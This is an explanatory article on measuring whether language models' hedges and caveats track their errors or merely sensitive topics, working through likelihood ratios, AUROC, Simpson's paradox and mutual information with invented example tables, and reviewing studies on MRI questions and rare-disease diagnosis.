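# Do language models hedge where they are likely to be wrong, or only where the topic is sensitive?

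## What a hedge is and how its link to error is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often hedge their answers to medical and legal questions with softening phrases such as "it may be", "this is probably" or "consult a doctor". A hedge could indicate that the particular answer is shaky, or it could appear just because the subject is medical or legal. Researchers try to distinguish the two by comparing how often hedges appear in wrong answers and in right ones.

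Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is a safe painkiller. One reply might correctly say that ibuprofen will probably raise the risk of bleeding, and that the person should check with a doctor. Another might say that the person should check with a doctor but that ibuprofen is probably fine, which is wrong and dangerous. Both replies contain "probably" and the advice to see a doctor, so these caveats don't help the reader tell which reply to trust. But two replies are too few to show whether hedging is linked to error. If "probably" appeared three times as often in wrong answers as in right ones, it would be some evidence that an answer is wrong.

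### Hedges, disclaimers, referrals and stated confidence

A hedge is wording that lowers the certainty of a particular claim, such as "might", "probably" or "I think". Hedges are one kind of epistemic marker, a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) divides these markers into weakeners, which lower certainty ("I'm not sure, maybe it's…"), and strengtheners, which raise it ("I'm 100% certain it's…").

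A disclaimer is a general statement of the model's limits, such as "I am not a doctor", that isn't attached to any particular claim. A referral is advice to consult a professional. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as a disclaimer, but not "I suggest you consult your physician", because the second doesn't state the model's own limits. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice from 41 models, found a referral in 85% of 35,055 answers and a disclaimer in 11%, so a study that combined the two would mostly be counting referrals.

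Stated confidence is a number or phrase that a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. In an example from *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), OpenAI's GPT-3 answers that 23 divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, then adds "Confidence: Medium". Most people never ask, so they see unprompted hedging, the hedges a model produces without being asked how sure it is. A model's stated confidence may not match its unprompted hedging.

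### Two hypotheses that can both be true

Hedging is error-tracking if, within the same topic, hedges are more frequent on wrong answers than on right ones. It is topic-tracking if hedges are more frequent in some topics than in others, whether or not the answers are correct.

A model can hedge more on sensitive topics and also hedge more where it is likely to be wrong. For example, it could hedge 40% of its medical answers and 5% of its geography answers, and still hedge its wrong medical answers twice as often as its right ones. It could also hedge at the same rate everywhere. A high rate of hedging in medical answers therefore doesn't show whether the model hedges more when it is wrong. To find out, someone has to mark the answers right or wrong and count the hedges in each group.

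### The two-by-two table

Take 500 answers to questions about drug interactions, with numbers invented for the purpose.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Not hedged | 70 | 360 | 430 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Doctors use the same table to judge a diagnostic test, and *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) explains the arithmetic for eye clinics. For language models, a hedge counts as a positive test and an error counts as the disease.

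The columns give a hedge rate of 30 in 100, or 30%, on wrong answers and 40 in 400, or 10%, on right ones. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second, which is 3, so a hedge is three times as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one. A ratio of 1 would mean that a hedge carries no information about whether the answer is wrong. On Parikh and colleagues' scale, ratios between 1 and 2 raise the likelihood of disease minimally, ratios from 2 to 5 raise it a little, and only ratios above 10 are large and often conclusive.

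Of the 70 hedged answers, 30 are wrong (43%), compared with 70 of the 430 unhedged ones (16%). The likelihood ratio gives the same 43%. Before considering the wording, the odds of an error are 100 to 400, or 0.25. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 0.75 for a hedged answer, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

The row figures change with the difficulty of the questions, even if the column figures stay the same. Suppose half of the 500 answers were wrong and the model still hedged on 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Then 75 wrong answers and 25 right ones would carry a hedge, and the error rate among hedged answers would rise from 43% to 75%. Marker accuracy, the share of answers containing a given epistemic marker that are correct, would fall from 57% to 25%. This is one reason a table that pools easy and hard topics can mislead.

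The 70 wrong answers with no hedge are the most worrying cell, because people usually rely on plainly worded answers. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. After a weakener, participants chose to look it up about 90% of the time. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings with a strengthener.

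### One number for the whole table

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) combines both hedge rates into one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer carries a stronger hedge than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means hedge strength is no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

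The 100 wrong and 400 right answers in the invented table form 40,000 such pairs. In 10,800 of them (30 × 360) only the wrong answer has a hedge, and in 2,800 (70 × 40) only the right one does. The other 26,400 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (10,800 + 13,200) / 40,000 = 0.60.

Write *w* for the hedge rate on wrong answers and *r* for the rate on right ones. For a plain yes/no hedge the general formula is

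AUROC = *w*(1 − *r*) + ½[*wr* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)] = 0.5 + (*w* − *r*)/2.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves the equivalent result for medical tests and warns that the treatment of ties matters a great deal when a test has only two outcomes. If ties get no credit, only *w*(1 − *r*) remains, which is 0.27 in the example and looks far worse than guessing. Muschelli found two commands in the statistics package Stata that returned 0.60 and 0.36 for the same data.

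The formula closely matches a published result. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found hedges on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, for which the formula gives 0.568. They report 0.56, using a scale that also has a level for assertive wording.

An AUROC near 0.5 can mean that hedges are uninformative or just that they are rare. If a model hedged 5 of its 100 wrong answers and none of its right ones, every hedge would mark an error, but the AUROC would be only 0.525. Reporting the hedge rates for right and wrong answers alongside the AUROC helps distinguish the two cases.

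### Discrimination is not calibration

The likelihood ratio and the AUROC both measure discrimination, which is how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones. Calibration is how closely expressed confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Lin and colleagues define a model as calibrated if the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Medical statisticians also have a much weaker standard, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call mean calibration in *Calibration*. It compares only the average predicted risk with the overall rate of events.

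A model can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. Suppose it attached "I am 80% sure" to all 500 answers above. Since 400 of them are right, its calibration is perfect. But every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the reader can't tell which 100 answers to distrust. Conversely, a model that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but terrible calibration, because all the answers at 98% would be false.

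*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice exam and scored the hedging language in their answers. Across the models, calibration and discrimination were nearly uncorrelated. For example, a model that softened all its medical answers by the same suitable amount could have the right average confidence, but its caveats would reflect only the topic.

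### Finding the hedges

All these figures require sorting the answers into hedged and unhedged. Researchers do this in three main ways, and each makes different mistakes.

The simplest way to find hedges is with a word list. Zhou and colleagues read through model answers, wrote search patterns for the markers they saw and checked random samples of 100 by hand. They repeated this six times before accuracy passed 90%, and ended with 105 expressions that weaken a claim and 76 that strengthen one. Word lists typically miss phrasings that their makers did not think of. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, compared a hedge list with expert annotation and found that 89% of the sentences it flagged contained a hedge, but that it flagged only 66% of the sentences with hedges. When Kwon added forty terms to catch a set of unusual hedges and attributions, the share caught on that set rose from 25% to 92%, but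 on a new set of the same kind it was only 14%. A language model given one sentence at a time found 17 percentage points more of the hedges than the list did, with about as few false alarms.

Misses of this kind make hedging look less informative than it is. If a list caught 66% of the hedges in both the right and wrong answers in the invented table, with no false alarms, the measured hedge rates would drop to 19.8% for wrong answers and 6.6% for right ones. The likelihood ratio would stay at 3, but the AUROC would fall from 0.60 to 0.57.

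Human coders can recognise hedges that are not on any list, but they have to agree on what counts as one. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two of the researchers sorted answers into hedged, qualified and assertive. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.498 at first and 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. Coders who agree can still share a mistake. When marking correctness, the same two had both labelled many requests for clarification as wrong answers, including all 19 in the sample they both scored. A later audit reclassified 247 replies. Requests for clarification often contain phrases like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", so counting them as errors can create a link between hedging and error that is absent from the real answers.

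The third way is to have another language model judge how certain an answer sounds. *MetaFaith* (2025) compared several such judges with human ratings of hedge phrases. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.665 with the human ratings, which is decent but too low to treat the two as interchangeable. Judges tend to score the same wording differently depending on whether the claim is true. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gave models sentences in which a named speaker believes something is, say, "likely", and asked how probable the speaker thinks it is. The score should depend only on the phrase, but the six best models scored the same phrases an average of 7 points out of 100 lower when the statement was false than when it was true, a much bigger gap than people showed.

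That error is worse for this question than a short word list, because the judge rates wrong answers as more hedged for being wrong, which creates the link between hedging and error that is under test. Tao and colleagues found a similar problem. Their judge gave high uncertainty scores to badly formatted answers from small models. Many of those answers were also incorrect, so the small models appeared better at flagging their errors than they were.

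### Early measurements

In 2022 Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic problems to give a confidence with each answer. Its confidence was reasonably well calibrated, and stayed moderately so on new kinds of problem. But the training label for each problem was GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem, so even 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low confidence, because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplication. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would be calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a reader tell which answers within a type were wrong. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that were publicly available in 2023. Without special instructions, only about 5% of answers contained any epistemic marker. Even across 48 prompts that asked for reasoning, a degree of certainty or both, only 14%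 of answers had weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) and 20% had strengtheners (expressions of certainty). Of the answers with weakeners, 32% were right, compared with 53% of those with strengtheners. We would expect such a gap if models hedge where they are likely to be wrong, but most of the markers came in response to a request, and the study pooled questions from 57 subjects.

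## How topic differences can imitate or hide a link to error

The 32% and 53% accuracy figures for the 2023 models mix easy subjects with hard ones. If a model's error rate and hedging rate both vary by subject, pooling the subjects can make hedging look linked to error even when the two are unrelated within each subject. Pooling can also hide a link that is present in every subject. As an illustration, two invented models each answer 1,000 medical questions and 1,000 general-knowledge questions, and each gets a quarter of the 2,000 wrong.

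### A link that comes only from pooling

Model A is wrong in 40% of its medical answers and 10% of its general ones. It hedges 60% of its medical answers and 10% of its general ones, and within each topic it hedges right and wrong answers at the same rate.

| Model A | Wrong answers | Wrong and hedged | Right answers | Right and hedged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 400 | 240 (60%) | 600 | 360 (60%) | 0.50 |
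| General knowledge | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 90 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 500 | 250 (50%) | 1,500 | 450 (30%) | 0.60 |

Within each topic, a wrong answer is no more likely to contain a hedge than a right one. In the pooled row, a wrong answer is 1.67 times as likely to contain one, and the AUROC rises to 0.60. The pooled figures are higher because 400 of the 500 wrong answers are medical, and medical answers contain most of the hedges.

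The 500 wrong and 1,500 right answers form 750,000 pairs. In 330,000 of them both answers are on the same topic, and the AUROC for those pairs is 0.50. The other 420,000 compare a medical answer with a general one, and their AUROC is 0.68, so the apparent link comes entirely from them. But someone who asks about ibuprofen wants to know whether to trust the answer, and comparing it with answers about capital cities doesn't help. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue the same for hospitals. When doctors use a risk score to decide whom to treat at one centre, how well it ranks that centre's patients matters most.

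Pooling has a similar effect on real confidence scores. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested MiniCPM-o 4.5, a model that accepts text, images, audio and video, on four sets of questions that differed greatly in difficulty. The model's stated confidence that its answers were correct had a pooled AUROC of 0.698, but the average over the four sets was only 0.656. A score based on the model's reasoning steps had a much lower pooled AUROC (0.650) but a slightly higher average (0.660).

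The gap can be much larger. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the same maths and science questions many times, and scored each answer's certainty from the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. The AUROC was 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. About 99% of all pairs were from different questions, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799.

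Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a small program to predict from the question alone whether Meta's Llama 3 8B would get it right. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, but the highest score fell to 0.58 when they tested the program on subject areas absent from its training. So a pooled AUROC of 0.60 for hedges would be weak evidence that a model recognises its own errors, since a program that reads only the questions can do better.

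### A link that pooling hides

Model B gets 10% of its medical answers wrong and 40% of its general ones, but it hedges more on the medical ones. Within each topic, it hedges wrong answers more than right ones.

| Model B | Wrong answers | Wrong and hedged | Right answers | Right and hedged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 100 | 70 (70%) | 900 | 450 (50%) | 0.60 |
| General knowledge | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 30 (5%) | 0.575 |
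| Pooled | 500 | 150 (30%) | 1,500 | 480 (32%) | 0.49 |

The model is four times as likely to hedge on a general-knowledge answer if the answer is wrong. The pooled row shows no link between hedging and error because most of the right answers are medical, and the model hedges half of those. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Medical statisticians have found both problems when evaluating diagnostic tests. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) shows that if another variable shifts the test results, accuracy calculated from pooled data can be too high or too low. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes software for such analyses, adds that pooling can mislead even if the test is equally accurate in every group.

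A decent overall score can also hide a topic where a model's confidence doesn't track whether it is right. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall and 0.889 in applied and professional subjects, but only 0.485 in natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

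### Splitting the information in a hedge

Let *H* stand for whether an answer has a hedge, *E* for whether it is wrong and *T* for its topic. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For anything that happens with probability *p*, the uncertainty about whether it happens is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

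Model A hedges 35% of its answers overall, so the uncertainty about *H* is 0.934 bits. When the topic is known, the uncertainty is 0.971 bits for a medical answer (60% hedged) and 0.469 bits for a general one (10% hedged), or 0.720 bits on average. Knowing the topic therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.214 bits, which is I(*H*; *T*), the mutual information between hedge and topic.

If that person then learns whether the answer is wrong, the uncertainty about *H* may fall again. This further reduction is I(*H*; *E* | *T*), the information that hedge and error share within topics. The two steps add up to everything that topic and error together reveal about the hedge:

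I(*H*; *E*, *T*) = I(*H*; *T*) + I(*H*; *E* | *T*).

The first term on the right measures topic-tracking and the second measures error-tracking.

| Information in bits | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge and topic (topic-tracking) | 0.214 | 0.149 |
| Hedge and error within topics (error-tracking) | 0 | 0.025 |
| Total | 0.214 | 0.174 |
| Hedge and error with topic ignored | 0.023 | 0.0003 |

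A pooled study measures the bottom row, not either of the two terms. The value in that row is clearly above zero for Model A, whose hedging doesn't track error, and almost zero for Model B, whose hedging does to some extent.

Model B's 0.025 bits are easier to judge as a share of the uncertainty about error. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) divides the information in a model's stated confidence by the total uncertainty about whether its answers are correct. The same calculation within topics shows that Model B's hedges remove 3.5% of the uncertainty about error that remains when the topic is known. The measure is undefined if a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the total uncertainty is then zero.

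If a model adds "consult a doctor" to every answer, the phrase is certain to appear, so it carries no information about topic or error. If half the questions are medical and the model adds the phrase to all of those answers and no others, the phrase carries one bit of information about topic, but none about error beyond what the topic already gives. A caveat that appears in 99% of answers can't carry more than 0.08 bits of information about anything.

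Error-tracking can also raise the topic term. Suppose a third model, C, has Model A's error rates and hedges 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones in every topic. It will hedge 26% of its medical answers and 14% of its general ones, only because it makes more medical mistakes. Its topic term is 0.016 bits, although the topic has no effect of its own. Comparing hedge rates across topics among right answers only shows whether this has happened. Model C's rates are both 10%, while Model B's are 50% and 5%.

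Small samples also inflate the estimates, because chance differences count as information. With 50 answers in each of two topics, chance alone would produce about 0.014 bits on average, more than half of Model B's figure. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) deals with this by shuffling the confidence scores among the answers and comparing the real estimate with those from the shuffled data. A test of error-tracking has to shuffle the scores only within each topic.

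### Ways to separate topic from error

The most direct remedy is to compute a separate AUROC for each topic, which can then be averaged into a single number if needed. *ROCnReg* describes a standard method that weights each group by its share of the diseased patients, which here means each topic's share of the wrong answers. For Model B this gives 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.575 = 0.58, instead of the pooled 0.49.

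The main drawback of comparing answers within a topic is the small sample size. In Cacioli's data, the typical combination of model and subject area had only 20 errors, and the confidence intervals for the AUROC were typically about 0.2 wide. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, a model's pattern of strong and weak areas in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other (a median correlation of 0.16). Estimates of how often models hedge are also imprecise with so few errors. If 6 of 20 wrong answers contain a hedge, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. Each topic also combines different kinds of questions. "Medicine" includes dosage sums, anatomy and rare diseases, and if a model often gets questions about rare diseases wrong and always hedges on them, Model A's false link reappears within medicine.

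Regression can adjust for several such differences at once. A typical equation is

log-odds of a hedge = *a* + *b* × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if right) + topic effect + question effect.

The topic effect accounts for the extra hedging in medicine, so *b* measures how hedging changes with error within a topic, and *e* raised to the power *b* is the odds ratio. In Model B, the odds of a hedge are 2.3 times as high on a wrong medical answer as on a right one, and 4.75 times as high in general knowledge. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way to combine such ratios across groups, gives 3.3. The pooled odds ratio is 0.91, which wrongly implies that the model hedges less when it is wrong. A single *b* still hides the difference between the topics, so the equation should include a separate *b* for each.

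Regression adjusts only for what the researchers measured. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found confidence about 5 points higher on correct answers after adjusting for evidence strength, information quality and prompt format. Other differences between the cases could explain part of that gap. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured the difficulty of each question more directly, by counting how many of three other models solved it. Its new confidence score beat the model's stated confidence by 0.08 in AUROC overall, and by 0.05 among questions of equal difficulty.

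Question effects can also hide a real link between hedging and error. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions ten times each, always gets the same 20 wrong, and hedges on those 20 and no others. Its hedges match its errors exactly, but a comparison within questions can't show this because no question has both right and wrong answers. Such a comparison suits someone choosing among several answers to one question. For that use, *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) calls a score useless if it only separates easy questions from hard ones. But a patient who gets a single answer benefits from knowing that the question is hard.

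A model could produce such a hedge without any information specific to its own abilities, though. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve various problems, and found that a model's replies matched another model's performance about as well as its own. Controlling for topic can't show whether a hedge reflects the model's own weaknesses or features of questions that most models get wrong, but the difference matters little to a reader who only wants a warning.

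Researchers can change a question's difficulty while keeping its subject and correct answer the same, as Sadi and colleagues did by removing a key detail from each question. If hedges rise along with errors, the topic can't be the cause, but the model may be reacting to the visible gap in the question. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, missing information lowered confidence by about 5 points, while conflicting information had no detectable effect. A model that responds to missing details may still give no warning when it recalls a dose incorrectly. Researchers can also change the topic and keep the task the same. A nurse setting a drip and a gardener setting a hose may need the same calculation, and if the model hedges only for the nurse, the likely cause is the medical setting. This tests whether hedging follows the topic, but not whether it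 also follows error.

Finally, researchers can choose questions so that the model is equally accurate in each topic. For a yes/no hedge, the pooled AUROC then equals the average of the topic AUROCs, weighted by the number of questions. If both topics had a 25% error rate and the hedge rates stayed the same, Model A would hedge 35% of its wrong answers and 35% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.50. Model B would hedge 45% and 27.5%, for an AUROC of 0.59. However, questions that equalize accuracy for one model may not do so for another, and a set of unusually easy medical questions or unusually hard trivia may not resemble what people ask. Topics with equal average accuracy can also still differ in their mix of easy and hard questions.

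### When a topic-level hedge helps the reader

Hedging that tracks only the topic can still help a reader who doesn't know which topics are hard for the model. Of Model A's hedged answers, 36% are wrong, compared with 19% of the others. A reader who assumed that every answer had a 25% chance of being wrong would do better by checking the hedged ones first. The benefit disappears once the reader learns that 40% of the medical answers are wrong, because that is the error rate with or without a hedge. Until then, the reader may assume that an unhedged medical answer has a 19% chance of being wrong, when the actual chance is 40%.

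Any signal can be tested the same way, by how much it adds to what the reader already has. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) found that Gemini's stated confidence on medical exam questions had an AUROC of 0.751 by itself but improved another confidence score by only 0.002.

Hedging by topic does harm if the model is more cautious on topics where it makes fewer errors. Only 13% of Model B's hedged medical answers are wrong, compared with 36% of its unhedged general ones. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would check the more reliable group and accept the less reliable one. Caution in medicine can have another justification, since a mistake about a drug is usually more serious than a mistake about a film. But a warning about the stakes is not evidence that a particular answer is wrong, and a reader who knows the question is medical already has a reason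 to be careful.

### What a study has to report

Model B's hedges follow both topic and error, so a study has to check for each. To do that, it should report:

- The number of right and wrong answers in each topic, and how many of each have a hedge. Readers can then work out the error rates, likelihood ratios and AUROCs themselves.
- The same counts for each model. Pooling a weak model that hedges a lot with a strong one that rarely does creates the same false link as pooling topics.
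- The AUROC or odds ratio within topics, with a confidence interval, next to the pooled figure. If there are only 20 errors, a null result means little.
- Where the questions came from and what form they took. Just over half of the specialist questions in Sadi and colleagues' study came from a benchmark of trick questions, so its specialist and general results differ in more than subject.
- Separate counts for hedges, disclaimers and referrals, and whether the prompt asked the model to state its confidence.
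- How the researchers marked errors, what they did with refusals and requests for clarification, and whether the person or model that identified the hedges could tell which answers were wrong.

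## Hedges in specialist medical answers: MRI scanning and rare diseases

Taking every question from a single technical field can limit the effect of topic. In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) collected 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), from textbook physics to the operation of GE scanners. Most test recall of a single fact.

Radau first asked the questions in multiple-choice form, and every model got at least 93% right. But a one-letter reply can't include a hedge, and GPT-5.4 made only 40 mistakes. Radau then removed the options and had four models answer in their own words. About 2,500 of the 5,460 answers were wrong, including about 540 of GPT-5.4's. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the nine categories and overall.

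| Category | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and contrast | 67 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 92.5% | 76.1% |
| Pulse sequences | 330 | 82.4% | 78.2% | 80.0% | 54.8% |
| Safety | 142 | 67.6% | 69.0% | 66.2% | 34.5% |
| GE domain knowledge | 155 | 47.1% | 38.7% | 32.3% | 16.1% |
| GE scanner operations | 406 | 26.6% | 29.8% | 26.1% | 13.8% |
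| All nine categories | 1,365 | 61.1% | 60.3% | 58.4% | 37.1% |

Radau also tested whether hedging language, such as "maybe" or "possibly", predicted wrong answers. It did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for all four models.

### Hedges missed even the hardest categories

Every question is about MRI, so differences between broad domains such as medicine and geography can't explain this result. Error rates still differed widely between topics within MRI. GPT-5.4 got 4.5% of questions wrong on relaxation and contrast (how tissue signals fade, and the differences in brightness that result), compared with 70% on scanner operations.

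With gaps that wide, a signal can get a good pooled score without using any information about particular answers. Suppose GPT-5.4 had hedged every answer in the two GE categories and no others. The hedges would have covered 380 of its 542 wrong answers (70%) and 181 of its 823 right ones (22%), for an AUROC of 0.74. The same rule would have given 0.70 for Llama and 0.76 for Sonnet. These scores are far better than those of the models' real hedges.

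A pooled AUROC of 0.50 could still hide a link between hedging and errors within categories, as it did for the invented Model B. For that to happen here, the models would have to hedge more on the physics questions they usually get right than on the GE questions they usually get wrong, by about enough to cancel the link. It's unlikely that all four did so, but ruling it out would require hedge rates for each category, which Radau doesn't report.

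Some of the wrong answers were close to the right ones. On a question about GE's version of parallel imaging, a way to speed up scans, Sonnet answered GRAPPA, a prominent technique associated with other manufacturers, instead of ARC, the GE term. On another question, it confidently listed three kinds of image artifact, but the GE manual classifies them differently. One reason errors like these weren't hedged may be that the model can produce a familiar but misapplied term as fluently as a correct answer.

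The questions are also unlike those patients ask. Most are about physics or equipment, and only 142 are about safety. The result therefore doesn't show whether models hedge more on medicine than on other subjects, or how well hedges predict errors in advice about someone's symptoms.

### Limits of the MRI result

Radau's hedging analysis takes up one paragraph in an appendix. The paper gives "maybe" and "possibly" as examples of hedges, but doesn't explain how it detected or scored them. It also reports no hedge rates or confidence intervals.

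The sample was probably large enough to reveal a weak link like the AUROC of 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found. Each model gave more than 500 right answers and more than 500 wrong ones, so the margin of error for the AUROC is about 0.03 either way.

A bigger concern is that hedges may have been rare, or that the word list may have missed most of them. Either would keep the AUROC close to 0.50. The models may have hedged often and at random, or hardly ever. If they hardly ever hedged, a hedge might still be worth taking seriously. In both cases, the absence of a hedge gives the reader almost no extra reason to trust an answer.

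One model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, marked every answer right or wrong. Its marks agreed with human ones on 122 (89.7%) of the 136 Sonnet answers that Radau checked. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, Grok rejected an answer that the human accepted. Radau says this sample contains every question from the two harder difficulty levels, but there are 231 of those, so it's unclear how the 136 were chosen. Marking mistakes tend to weaken the measured link between hedging and wrong answers. If the mistakes were unrelated to hedging and occurred at the rates in this sample, a true AUROC of 0.60 would shrink to about 0.58, so Grok's strictness can't explain the 0.50 by itself.

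Radau also added a sentence to the questions in the two GE categories, telling the model to assume a GE SIGNA Premier 3T scanner. This cut what Radau calls "context-hedging" from 1.7% to 0.07%. In these replies the model declined to answer because the question didn't name the scanner, so they are closer to refusals than to hedges. Keeping them all and counting each as a hedged wrong answer would have raised the AUROC by only about 0.02.

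Radau concludes that users can't identify unreliable answers from "expressed confidence or hedging alone". The analysis supports this only for confidence and hedging that the models expressed unprompted, because Radau didn't ask them how sure they were. A planned follow-up study will ask them.

### Self-corrections in rare-disease diagnosis

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, count self-corrections such as "wait", "however" and "let me reconsider" in the reasoning that the model writes before its diagnosis. They divide the count for wrong answers by the count for right ones, so a ratio of 1.0 means the phrases don't indicate error. They describe this as a measure of hedging. These phrases aren't hedges in the sense used here, because "however", for example, can introduce a firm claim as easily as a doubtful one.

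The study tested three small models on 2,000 published case reports, eight for each of 250 rare diseases. One model, the "teacher", was a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), trained on the output of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. For 18,388 other cases, Singh and colleagues gave the teacher the correct diagnosis and had it write out reasoning that led to it. They then trained a "student", Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce that reasoning from the case description alone.

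The teacher often wrote phrases such as "the ground truth is nemaline myopathy" because it had access to the answer. As a side effect of this training, the student used such phrases in 33.9% of the test cases, although it had no access to the answer and usually named the wrong disease. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a second student on the same reasoning with those phrases removed.

| | Teacher | Student | Filtered student |
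|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 15.5% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Self-corrections per answer | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Self-corrections, wrong-to-right ratio | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 1.10 to 2.06 | 1.30 to 1.79 | 0.96 to 1.95 |
| Hedges per answer | 4.09 | 4.53 | 2.12 |

All three ratios are above 1, though the filtered student's interval includes 1. Singh and colleagues call the higher ratios a sign of miscalibration, but the opposite seems true. If a model corrects itself more often when it is wrong, its corrections warn readers of possible errors, and a larger ratio makes them more useful for this.

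The last row of the table gives the number of real hedges, such as "could be" and "I'm not sure". Singh and colleagues write that all three models expressed more uncertainty when they were wrong, but they don't give separate hedge counts for right and wrong answers, so the study has no wrong-to-right ratio for the hedges themselves.

The self-correction ratios also correspond to a weak signal. If no answer contained more than one self-correction, the teacher's figures would mean that about 29% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones contained one, for an AUROC of about 0.55. Its diagnoses would be wrong about 89% of the time with a self-correction and 83% without one. The filtered student's AUROC would be about 0.52 under the same assumption. The first student made too many self-corrections for the assumption to be reasonable.

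Part of even this small difference may come from the length of the reasoning. The models wrote more when they were wrong, longer text has more room for "however", and the ratio doesn't adjust for length. The ratio also pools 250 diseases of very different difficulty. For 115 of them, every model got less than a quarter of the cases right, so the ratio could partly reflect which diseases are hard.

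Singh and colleagues suggest that the first student's "ground truth" phrases prompted extra self-correction, because its reasoning then gave arguments against the supposed answer. The phrases appeared in 37% of this student's wrong answers and 21% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.7. Although they sound completely certain, they were at least as good a sign of error in this student as self-corrections were.

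### Whether training changed the signal

Removing the "ground truth" phrases from the training text cut self-corrections from 0.83 to 0.15 per answer and hedges by more than half. The wrong-to-right ratio fell from 1.51 to 1.34, but the intervals overlap so much that the drop could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues also trained each student only once, so they can't tell how much the ratio would vary between training runs.

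The study also cannot show whether training gave the student model a signal it lacked before. Singh and colleagues tested the original Qwen model without the same written reasoning, so there is no ratio from before training to compare with.

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters before and after training it on a stronger model's solutions to questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Another model marked each step of its reasoning, with instructions to ignore how confident the step sounded. Training raised the share of correct final answers from 72.9% to 76.3%, but the share of reasoning steps with a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their origin also found more errors after training.

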